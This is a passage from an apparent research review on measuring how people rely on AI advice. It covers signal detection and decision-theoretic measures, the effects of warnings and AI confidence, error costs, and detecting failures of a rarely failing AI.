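The two ways of defining the signal are equivalent when the AI gives only a yes-or-no answer. Among cases that the AI labels "safe", asking whether its advice is wrong is the same as asking whether the case is dangerous. So a reviewer with no other information can detect wrong "safe" labels no better than they can recognise danger in those cases unaided.

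This limits what even a perfectly sensible reviewer can do. Suppose an AI is 90% accurate on both safe and dangerous cases, half the cases are dangerous, and the reviewer has a d′ of 1.5. To be right as often as possible, the reviewer should set c at ln 9 / 1.5, or 1.46. The reviewer will then override 1.3% of the AI's right answers and catch only 24% of its wrong ones, for a final accuracy of 91.2%. If the AI gave graded evidence, ideally combining it with the reviewer's own evidence would raise accuracy to 93.1%. The over-reliance rate of 76% results from the best policy for a reviewer who counts all mistakes equally, even though it sounds like gross carelessness.

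### Telling people to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether a warning helps. Their 131 participants classified images. Some judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and others sorted abstract shapes into two types by rules they had to work out. They worked alone in the first session and saw advice that supposedly came from an AI in the second. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and then returned to 90%. Before the second session, one group read that the AI generally performed well and that they should use its advice. The other group read this too, along with a warning to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

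The experiment produced far fewer cases of wrong advice than of right advice, so Peters and Scharlau used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each participant's d′ and c together with the averages for each group. The model gives a range of plausible values for each estimate, and the range is wider where there are fewer cases. Their d′ measures how well people classified the images. To see the effect of advice, they subtracted each person's d′ in the first session from their d′ in the second.

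| Change in d′ with advice | Told to be sceptical | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | +0.85 | +0.89 |
| Advice right | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Advice wrong | −0.64 | −0.68 |

The sceptical group gained slightly less overall. It benefited less from right advice and had no detectable protection against wrong advice. Peters and Scharlau suggest that the disclaimers on chatbots may be similarly ineffective, though they cite another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout reduced over-reliance.

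Their counts of accepted and rejected advice can also be used to calculate d′ and c with wrong advice as the signal. Pooled over participants, the sceptical group overrode 55.8% of wrong advice and 14.9% of right advice, which gives a d′ of 1.19 and a c of 0.45. For the neutral group, the figures were 54.0% and 14.1%, which give a d′ of 1.17 and a c of 0.49. The warning barely changed either measure. A general warning might be expected to lower c without changing d′, so the participants seem to have largely ignored this one.

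The results also fit the finding that people make least use of the best aids. When the advice was 90% accurate, participants had a d′ of about 2.0. The advice alone had a d′ of 2.56, and ideally combining it with the participants' own judgement, which had an average unaided d′ of 0.95, would give 2.7. When the advice averaged 60% accuracy, participants had a d′ of 1.3 to 1.4, somewhat above the 1.1 predicted for an ideal combination, perhaps because they had practised since the first session.

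How an AI presents its help can shift the criterion without any warning. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words had a particular theme. A control group worked alone, some people received recommendations from an AI that was 70% accurate, and others received only tools for exploring the evidence. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before saying the theme was present. Their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the control group's 1.16, while the c of the group with only exploration tools did not differ significantly from the control group's. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion was no different.

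Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. It would be serious for a forensic analyst deciding whether to accuse a suspect, but it may not have made these participants' decisions worse. If half the word sets contained the theme and both mistakes were equally bad, the best criterion would be zero, and the recommendations moved people closer to zero.

### What the AI's confidence can add

A and B do better than they could have with the bare answers alone. If they had always kept their first judgement, they would have overridden 38 of the 50 wrong pieces of advice and 190 of the 950 right ones, for a d′ of 1.55 and a c of 0.07. Becoming more accepting would have raised c but left d′ unchanged. Their final d′ of 2.00 therefore implies that they gained new evidence after their first judgement. They may have taken a second look at the case, or the AI may have indicated how sure it was. Independent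 evidence with a d′ of 1.27 would be enough to raise their d′ from 1.55 to 2.00, by the formula for combining evidence.

An AI's confidence helps only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy*, by ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers, calls this metacognitive sensitivity and measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability is known as the area under the curve (AUC). At 0.5 the confidence is useless and at 1 it separates right from wrong perfectly. On the theory's assumptions,

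AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

so an AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a d′ of 1.0, and 0.99 to a d′ of 3.3. Someone who knew nothing about the cases could detect the AI's errors only as well as its confidence did.

An AI's confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for telling wrong advice from right advice. An AI that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

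Li and Steyvers tested the idea with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which colour was most common. They gave a first answer, saw the answer and confidence of one of five simulated AI systems, and could then revise their first answer.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of AI's confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
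| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People did as well with an AI that was right 55% of the time as with one that was right 66% of the time, as long as they could use the less accurate AI's confidence to tell when it was wrong. An organisation that chose between AI systems on accuracy alone could easily pick the less helpful one. However, the participants learnt the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they could find out what the AI's confidence meant. Reviewers at work seldom get this feedback.

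An AI's stated confidence can be worse than none when it does not match whether the AI is right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them and expressed high, medium or low confidence. In eight puzzles the confidence matched the answer, meaning the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. In seven it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight matched puzzles and by 2 points on the seven mismatched ones.

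People were much more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice when the AI was highly confident. Fregosi and colleagues' index of this was 0.46 for confident wrong advice and 0.14 for unconfident wrong advice. People followed the AI's confidence even though it was almost useless as a guide, matching the correctness of the advice in eight cases and not in the other seven. They may have had little choice, because the puzzles were hard (people in a pilot study solved about 26% of them) and nobody told the participants how reliable the confidence was.

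Displaying an automated system's confidence does not always help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people chose between a plan the system recommended and an alternative. Making the system's reasoning more transparent improved their choices, but showing its confidence did not.

A high AUC can also hide dangerous errors, because it averages over all errors. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors, ten of them high-stakes. Its confidence separates the 40 ordinary errors from its right answers with an AUC of 0.95, but it is as confident about the ten high-stakes errors as about its right answers, an AUC of 0.5. The overall AUC is still 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, yet a reviewer who used confidence to decide which advice to check would be no more likely to check a high-stakes error than a right answer.

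### When d′ is misleading

The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion varies as much for wrong advice as for right advice. This is often untrue, especially if some of the AI's errors are obvious and others are very hard to see. Suppose the standard deviation of suspicion is 1.5 times as large for wrong advice as for right advice, and a reviewer has a hit rate of 48% and a false alarm rate of 2%, which gives a d′ of 2.00. If a warning makes the reviewer lower the threshold until the false alarm rate reaches 16%, the hit rate will rise to 74%. The formula now gives a d′ of 1.65, so the warning appears to have made the reviewer worse at spotting errors, although only the threshold has changed.

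Researchers can avoid assuming that the two bell curves are equally wide by asking reviewers how sure they are that each piece of advice is wrong. Each level of certainty can be treated as a threshold with its own hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives a curve, and the area under it measures sensitivity. Collecting these ratings takes extra effort, and ordinary records of acceptances and overrides do not include them.

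If a reviewer catches all of the errors or none, the z of that rate is infinite, so researchers replace 0% and 100% with slightly less extreme rates. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* both replace 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases. Peters and Scharlau instead add 0.5 to every count, even when no rate is extreme. The choice hardly matters with many cases, but it can determine the result with ten.

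Even without extreme rates, few errors make for an imprecise d′. The approximate variance of each z is

variance of z(p) = p(1 − p) / (n × h²)

where p is the rate, n the number of cases behind it and h the height of the standard bell curve at z(p). For A and B, this gives a standard error of 0.20 and a 95% confidence interval for d′ of about 1.6 to 2.4. Nearly four fifths of the variance comes from the 50 errors, even though they are only 5% of the cases. Collecting another thousand pieces of right advice would therefore barely help.

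### Sensitivity to ordinary and dangerous errors

A pooled d′ combines errors a reviewer easily detects with errors the same reviewer cannot see. Calculating d′ separately for each kind of error, using the same 2% false-alarm rate, distinguishes A from B.

| | A's hits | A's d′ | B's hits | B's d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 24 of 50 | 2.00 | 24 of 50 | 2.00 |
| Ordinary errors | 24 of 40 | 2.31 | 16 of 40 | 1.80 |
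| High-stakes failures | 0 of 10 | 0.41 (corrected) | 8 of 10 | 2.90 |

B's figure for the high-stakes failures is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.0 to 3.8, but it is far above A's. A's 0.41 depends entirely on the correction. Replacing 0 of 10 with 0.5/10 gives A a hit rate of 5%, which is higher than its false-alarm rate, so A seems slightly sensitive even though it caught none of the failures. Adding 0.5 to every count instead gives 0.35. If A had missed 100 out of 100 failures, the 0.5/n correction would give −0.52. The plain count, 0 of 10, is more informative than any of these estimates.

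A's first judgement was right in eight of the ten dangerous cases, so the low d′ on those cases may come from A's criterion for contradicting the label "safe" rather than from an inability to recognise danger. The table can't be used to check this because its false-alarm rate covers right advice of every kind.

To find out, the hospital would need to know how often A overrides "safe" labels that are correct. If A never does, A is accepting the label automatically and needs to be more willing to contradict it. If A overrides some correct "safe" labels but no incorrect ones, A is doubting the label in the wrong cases, and more scepticism would mainly produce more false alarms.

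## Putting a price on errors: decision-theoretic measures

A reviewer who accepts advice that turns out to be wrong may still have made a reasonable choice. The over-reliance rate counts every acceptance of wrong advice against the reviewer, even if nothing in the case could have revealed the error. In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the quality of a choice depends on what the person could have expected at the time. Decision-theoretic measures also weight each kind of mistake by the harm it causes, so a single number can reflect both how often a reviewer is wrong and how serious the mistakes are.

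### Reasonable bets with bad outcomes

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use the term "outcome-graded reliance" for the usual standard, under which accepting advice is appropriate only if the advice proves right. They object that someone who consults the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky result did not choose the wrong doctor. They also describe two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same prediction. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the AI counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other.

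Under their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, a person should follow the AI whenever it is expected to do better than the person would alone. Accepting advice from a far more accurate AI is therefore appropriate even when that advice is wrong.

Grading reliance by outcomes can also hide large differences in performance. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when the AI is right, and they answer for themselves when it is wrong. Their reliance is almost flawless, but Avery gets 82% right with the AI (80% alone), while Blake gets 55% (50% alone).

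To measure outcome-graded reliance, an organisation needs only the advice, the final decisions and the correct answers. Measuring strategy-graded reliance also requires an estimate of how likely the AI and the person each were to be right, given what the person knew. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly argues that a definition of appropriate reliance has to allow for the limited information available when someone decides.

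The result depends heavily on which information counts. People who know only how accurate they and the AI have been in the past can't do better than always following whichever has been more accurate. They can do better if they also know something about the case. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow, where they know it errs. People can also use what they know about particular kinds of advice, for example by checking only negative results from an AI that rarely gives false positives.

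If only past performance counts, Reviewer A was right to accept the AI's answer in all ten cases where it made a dangerous error, because the AI is correct in 95% of cases and A alone in 79.8%. If the ten cases shared a feature that A should have recognised as a weakness of the AI, perhaps none of the acceptances was appropriate. Fok and Weld's rule is also a poor guide if one kind of error does much more harm than another, because it is based on who is more likely to be correct.

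### Comparing a person with an ideal chooser

Guo and colleagues define a reasonable strategy in a way researchers can calculate. They treat the person's first judgement and the AI's advice as two recommendations, and the final decision as a choice between them. Researchers need both recommendations, the final decision, the correct answer and a scoring rule that gives the value of each result. For now, the score is accuracy.

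The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. It is the same as the switch rate over disagreements, so for A and B it is 185 of 228, or 81.1%. Guo and colleagues then calculate three scores to compare with the person's own score.

| Score | Whose performance it describes | Value for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | The better of the person alone and the AI alone | 95.0% |
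| Rational benchmark | An ideal chooser who sees the case and both recommendations | 98.8% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | An ideal chooser who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did | 98.3% |
| Actual performance | The person with the AI | 95.5% |

The benchmark of 98.8% assumes an ideal chooser who knows which recommendation is right in every disagreement, and so makes a mistake only in the 12 cases where the first judgement and the AI are both wrong. Choosing between the two recommendations can therefore improve on the baseline by at most 3.8 percentage points.

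The ideal chooser follows the AI in the 190 disagreements where the AI is right, a reliance level of 83.3%. If the chooser may follow the AI only 185 times, as A and B did, the best strategy is to follow it in 185 of those 190 cases and keep the first judgement in the other 43 disagreements. Five of those 43 first judgements are wrong, so accuracy falls to 98.3%.

Guo and colleagues divide the person's shortfall into two losses, each expressed as a share of the possible gain:

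reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual performance) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases. For both A and B,

reliance loss = (98.8 − 98.3) / 3.8 = 13%

discrimination loss = (98.3 − 95.5) / 3.8 = 74%

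The remaining 13% is A and B's gain over the AI alone. They follow the AI almost as often as they should, and most of their loss comes from misjudging when to follow it.

Guo and colleagues say that people over-rely on the AI if their reliance level is above the ideal chooser's, and under-rely if it is below. By this definition, A slightly under-relies, despite accepting every dangerous error and having an over-reliance rate of 52%. The definition depends only on how often someone follows the AI, so it can conflict with the over-reliance rate.

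### How much should the ideal chooser know?

A chooser who knows who is right in every disagreement is an unrealistic standard. The calculation produces such a chooser when it overfits, treating accidents of a particular data set as general rules. If every case is unique, as with written reviews, a computer that looks for the best choice in each one memorises the answers. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound on what an ideal chooser could achieve.

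For a lower bound, they group similar cases into clusters and find the best choice for each cluster. Larger clusters discard useful detail, while very small ones cause overfitting again, so they check the results on held-out data.

The method fails when the ideal chooser has too little information. A chooser who knew only that A and the AI disagreed would always follow the AI, which is right in five out of six disagreements. The benchmark would then equal the baseline, and calculating either loss would mean dividing by zero. Guo and colleagues had a similar problem with an experiment on hotel reviews. The two yes-or-no recommendations alone could not produce a meaningful benchmark, so they included the text of the reviews.

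Between these extremes, suppose the ideal chooser tells right advice from wrong only as well as A and B do in their disagreements (d′ = 1.62), but uses the best possible criterion. Signal detection theory predicts that this chooser's final accuracy would be about 95.9%. A and B would then lose about half of the possible gain, entirely because they follow the AI too rarely, with no discrimination loss.

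The same decisions can therefore have a discrimination loss of 74% or zero, depending on what the ideal chooser is assumed to know. A large loss may mean that people are ignoring useful evidence or that no such evidence exists. Before blaming reviewers, an organisation could give specialists the same information for a sample of the cases and see how many errors they recognise.

### Three experiments reanalysed

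Guo and colleagues applied their measures to three published experiments. In one, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with different kinds of AI help. Lai and Tan had ranked the kinds of help by participants' accuracy and by how often they accepted the AI's advice. Guo and colleagues found that participants in every condition would have done better by always following the AI. Even an ideal chooser would have gained little from the participants' first judgements, because the AI was so much better than they were. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to showing whether people and AI can do better together than either can alone.

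In Lai and Tan's study, participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a similar reliance loss to those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its answer, but a smaller discrimination loss. The accuracy figure was the same for every review, so it did not reveal which advice was wrong, but it still helps people choose between the AI's answer and their own. Someone who knows that an AI is right about nine times in ten can follow it when unsure and keep their own answer when almost certain.

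The second experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than people alone or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that they made people rely on the AI too much.

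Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal chooser would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong advice. If participants had followed the AI just as often but in better-chosen cases, they would have come close to the benchmark. Making them more suspicious of the AI in general would have recovered only a small part of the loss.

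This result should be interpreted with some caution because the main analysis used the generous upper bound. The questions also had more than two answers, so the participant and the AI could disagree and both be wrong. In such cases, following the AI too often does not make the outcome worse, which helps keep reliance loss low. But Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusion with the clustered lower bound, so the conclusion does not depend on an ideal chooser who has memorised the answers.

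Fok and Weld argue that explanations rarely help people check individual answers, which is what people need if they are accepting wrong advice. An AI can show that a maze has a solution by drawing the route, which anyone can quickly check. Highlighting the words that influenced a judgement about a film review does not show that the judgement is right. In the research they surveyed, only explanations that let people verify answers clearly helped people with AI do better than either did alone. A meta-analysis cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that AI assistance improved performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further.

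In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. (This is separate from Fogliato and colleagues' later study of veterinary radiologists.) Some participants saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others answered first and could then revise. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore bring people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose the right cases. The evidence is weak, however, because the reliance result reverses when Guo and colleagues repeat the analysis with the lower bound in their appendix.

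In all three reanalyses, the scoring rule weights errors in both directions equally. For example, releasing someone who reoffends counts the same as detaining someone who would not have reoffended. Guo and colleagues' framework does not require equal weights, and changing the scoring rule finally distinguishes A from B.

### Pricing the dangerous errors

Suppose that accepting a high-stakes failure causes 100 units of harm and any other wrong decision causes 1. Harm could be measured in money, days of illness or some other unit. An unaided reviewer who passes a dangerous case as safe also causes 100 units of harm.

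| | High-stakes failures missed | Other wrong decisions | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 40 | 95.0% | 1,040 |
| A or B unaided | 2 | 200 | 79.8% | 400 |
| A with AI | 10 | 35 | 95.5% | 1,035 |
| B with AI | 2 | 43 | 95.5% | 243 |
| Ideal chooser | 2 | 10 | 98.8% | 210 |
| Ideal chooser who follows the AI 185 times | 2 | 15 | 98.3% | 215 |

The AI raises A's accuracy from 79.8% to 95.5% but more than doubles the total harm, from 400 to 1,035. With the AI, A makes 165 fewer minor mistakes but misses eight more dangerous cases. B makes 157 fewer minor mistakes with the AI and misses no additional dangerous cases, so B's total harm falls from 400 to 243.

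The baseline is now the unaided person, because ignoring the AI costs less than always following it. An ideal chooser could reduce the cost from 400 to 210, a possible gain of 190. With costs, a higher number is worse, so the subtractions run the other way:

A's discrimination loss = (1,035 − 215) / 190 = 432%

B's discrimination loss = (243 − 215) / 190 = 15%

The reliance loss is (215 − 210) / 190, or 3%, for both. A loss above 100% means the person would have done better by following the baseline policy, which for A means ignoring the AI. Reliance loss alone would not show this. A hospital that looked only at A's reliance level would still conclude that A should follow the AI slightly more often.

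The harm done by each kind of error also affects which strategy is reasonable. If A knows only the overall record of the AI and the unaided reviewer, following the AI is the better choice for accuracy but the worse one for preventing harm. But it would be unfair to call A careless if the hospital had always assessed reviewers on accuracy and never told them how much worse the dangerous errors were.

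### Who decides what an error costs?

The figure of 100 is invented, and a hospital, its patients and its insurers might each choose a different one. The table shows what happens as the cost of missing a high-stakes failure changes while every other mistake still costs 1.

| Cost of a missed failure | A with AI | B with AI | Unaided | AI alone | A's discrimination loss | B's discrimination loss |
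|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 202 | 50 | 74% | 74% |
| 10 | 135 | 63 | 220 | 140 | 91% | 25% |
| 100 | 1,035 | 243 | 400 | 1,040 | 432% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 10,035 | 2,043 | 2,200 | 10,040 | 4,221% | 15% |

If a missed failure is K times as bad as a minor mistake, A's total harm is 10K + 35 and B's is 2K + 43. B is the better reviewer whenever K is more than 1, and the hospital does not need an exact figure for K to know this. Without the AI, A's total is 2K + 200, so the AI reduces the harm if K is below about 20.6 and increases it if K is higher. People who disagree about whether K is 50 or 500 can still agree that A should not work with this AI unsupervised.

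Pricing errors also requires severity labels for the cases the AI gets right. The calculation above assumes that none of the 190 reviewer mistakes that the AI could correct was dangerous. Suppose instead that eight of them were dangerous cases that an unaided reviewer would have passed as safe, each also costing 100. The unaided cost would rise to 1,192. If A accepted 90% of these correct warnings, as A does with correct advice generally, A's expected cost with the AI would be about 1,114. The AI would then reduce the total harm, even though A still accepts all ten of its dangerous errors. An organisation that records the harm an AI causes but not the harm it prevents may wrongly decide to stop using it.

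*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers who consult a chatbot, argues for treating acting on a wrong answer as a worse mistake than rejecting a correct one. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and colleagues, but one who acts on a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. This weighting is reasonable when the usual care is good, but not when the chatbot has correctly spotted an emergency that the worker's training did not cover.

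Setting a high price on missed disease can also increase the number of mistakes. In a case study in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), missing a disease cost more than diagnosing one that was not there. Two of the AI advisers led the expert to make more errors overall, because they pushed towards diagnosing disease. The costs changed the expert's behaviour too, by making the expert less willing to accept advice that a suspected disease was absent and more willing to accept advice that an unsuspected one was present. (The same costs determine β*, the best criterion in signal detection theory.)

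The person who decides may face different costs from the people affected. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models someone who can either accept the AI's answer or make the effort to work out their own. If λ is the cost of that effort, ν the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one, accepting is the better choice whenever

P(AI right) > P(person right) − λ / (ν + β)

If avoiding the effort is worth a tenth of what the person has at stake, they are better off accepting an AI's answer even when it is nearly ten percentage points less likely to be right than their own. For the hospital, the same effort may be trivial compared with the harm to a patient. Accepting an answer can therefore be sensible for the reviewer even when it looks like misplaced trust to the hospital. If so, giving reviewers more time for each case or changing how they are rewarded may help more than training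 them to be sceptical.

### How people predict where an AI will fail

Someone who weighs the costs correctly still needs to know how likely the AI is to be right. Most people haven't seen an AI's results on every kind of case, so they have to generalise from a few answers. To study how they do this, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and moral reasoning.

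Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, so Vafa and colleagues focused on pairs that were likely to. They then trained a small language model to predict how people's beliefs would change. It predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than a right one (32%).

A more capable AI can produce worse results if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If users ask the first model only arithmetic questions, it makes no mistakes. If they assume the second can do all mathematics and ask it equal numbers of questions about arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it gets a third of them wrong.

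To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues scored people's predicted beliefs on each question as

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is how much more weight wrong answers receive. They then divided the average by its highest possible value. Each α corresponds to a person who uses the model only when at least α / (1 + α) sure that it will be right. If mistakes matter 99 times as much, for instance, the person needs to be 99% sure.

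| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become overconfident in capable models after brief interactions, with harmful results if mistakes have serious consequences.

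The reversal is small, however. At the 99% threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and each score came from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how much people believe a model's wrong answers, which was a little over 60% for every model. Dividing by the highest possible value also means that a model gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. GPT-4's low score therefore shows that people were about as likely to trust the best model's mistakes as the worst model's, but not that using GPT-4 would cause more total harm than using Alpaca.

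The eight models are also far weaker than current ones, and no published study seems to have repeated the comparison with newer models. Later experiments have instead examined how people form their expectations. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect AI to struggle with the same problems as humans. They used 414 school mathematics problems, on which ChatGPT 3.5 was right 82% of the time and people 67%. A problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it, but participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people found harder.

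This belief led some people to use the AI where they should not. In a further experiment, participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans were better on the easy problems (78% versus 66%) and the AI on the hard ones (66% versus 23%). When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". People may reasonably infer that a human who solves hard problems can also solve easy ones, but the same inference fails for AI.

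Beliefs can also carry over from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between the tasks. People whose final estimate of its accuracy on one task was ten percentage points higher than others' began the next task with an estimate three to four points higher. Within each task, people changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. These beliefs strongly predicted whether they accepted the AI's output.

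Even a small error in judging an AI's success rate can affect the quality of work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who thinks an AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true rate is 65%. This error widens the range of situations in which the worker hands over tasks and the quality of the work falls. But correcting the overall estimate may not be enough. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that an AI that is very good on average can still be hard to use well if people cannot see where it is unreliable.

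### When the recorded answer is the wrong standard

All of these calculations depend on knowing which answers were wrong. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, object that the recorded answer is often only an easily measured proxy for what the decision-maker cares about. Risk-assessment tools for courts, for example, predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. These tools often rate young defendants as high-risk, but judges sometimes release them because they consider young people less culpable. If the defendant is later arrested, the judge appears to have overridden correct advice, although the judge was applying a broader standard than the tool.

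Guerdan and colleagues describe a similar problem with a tool that helps social workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen reports of child abuse. It predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care within two years. Social workers have reported overriding it partly because they are concerned about whether the child is safe now. Training them to accept more of its advice might reduce their measured under-reliance while making their decisions worse.

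The effect on a reviewer's scores can be large. If all 19 of the "needless" overrides by A or B were correct by the standard that matters, the AI would have made 69 errors instead of 50, and the reviewer would have caught 43 of them. The catch rate would rise from 48% to 62%, the under-reliance rate would fall from 2% to zero, and final accuracy would be 97.4%.

Still, not every override should be presumed justified, since a reviewer who simply dislikes the AI could also claim to be following a broader standard. An organisation can test such claims by having independent experts, who do not know what the AI advised, judge a sample of disputed cases by the standard the decision is meant to serve.

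Decisions can also distort the recorded outcomes. If a social worker's intervention prevents abuse, a correct warning may later look like a false alarm. Guerdan and colleagues call this problem intervention effects. They use the term selective labels for cases where the outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions. For example, a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan.

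Many laboratory experiments avoid these difficulties by using tasks with clear answers, such as the nutritional content of food. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed earlier experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found that only a small fraction examined such problems with the recorded outcomes. Measures that work in the laboratory may therefore mislead when an organisation applies them to its own records.

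Selective labels are an especially serious problem when an AI calls a dangerous case "safe". If a reviewer accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have no further tests, and the hospital may never learn that the answer was wrong. If the reviewer overrides it, tests will reveal the danger. In the worst case, the hospital would record all ten failures that A accepted, and the two that B accepted, as correct decisions. A's recorded accuracy would be 96.5% and B's 95.7%. With the costs used above, A's recorded cost would be 35 and B's 43, so the hospital would conclude that A was the safer reviewer.

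## What people do when the AI rarely fails

Research on cockpit automation, X-ray images and driving suggests that people often catch a smaller share of failures when failures are rarer. Someone who catches 48% of errors from an AI that fails once in 20 cases may therefore catch a smaller share from one that fails once in 1,000. A reviewer who does well in a test full of errors may also do much worse at work if errors are rarer there.

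### Monitoring automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine failed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant (high or low) or switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures than people with varying reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

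This experiment mainly compared steady automation with changing automation. Its results suggest that people who are busy with other tasks pay less attention to automation that behaves predictably. The experiment is often cited as evidence that reliable automation makes people complacent, but its main comparison was not between rare and frequent failures.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested how well people notice a single failure. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) cites their experiment as an example of the first-failure effect, in which people who have seen automation work perfectly for some time respond very poorly when it first fails. However, a single failure gives only one yes-or-no result per person, and researchers need a comparison group that sees more failures to show that rarity causes the poor response.

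*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* compares aids with different initial error rates. It estimates that an aid's reliability had to fall by 2.5 percentage points from 75%, or by 4.6 points from 90%, before people had a 50% chance of reporting the decline within 100 trials.

The paper's fitted curves suggest that the more reliable aid made people less willing to report a decline, but no worse at detecting one. After 100 trials, a typical participant whose aid started at 75% reliability had a 68% chance of reporting a five-point decline and a 31% chance of reporting a decline that had not occurred. With the aid that started at 90%, the chances were 55% and 9%. Both d′ (1.5 versus 1.0) and the criterion (0.6 versus 0) were higher with the more reliable aid. The higher d′ is unsurprising, because a five-point decline raises the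 number of errors by half if the aid starts at 90% and by only a fifth if it starts at 75%.

### Searching for rare targets

The clearest evidence that rarity itself matters comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people looked for a tool among overlapping objects. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that they missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

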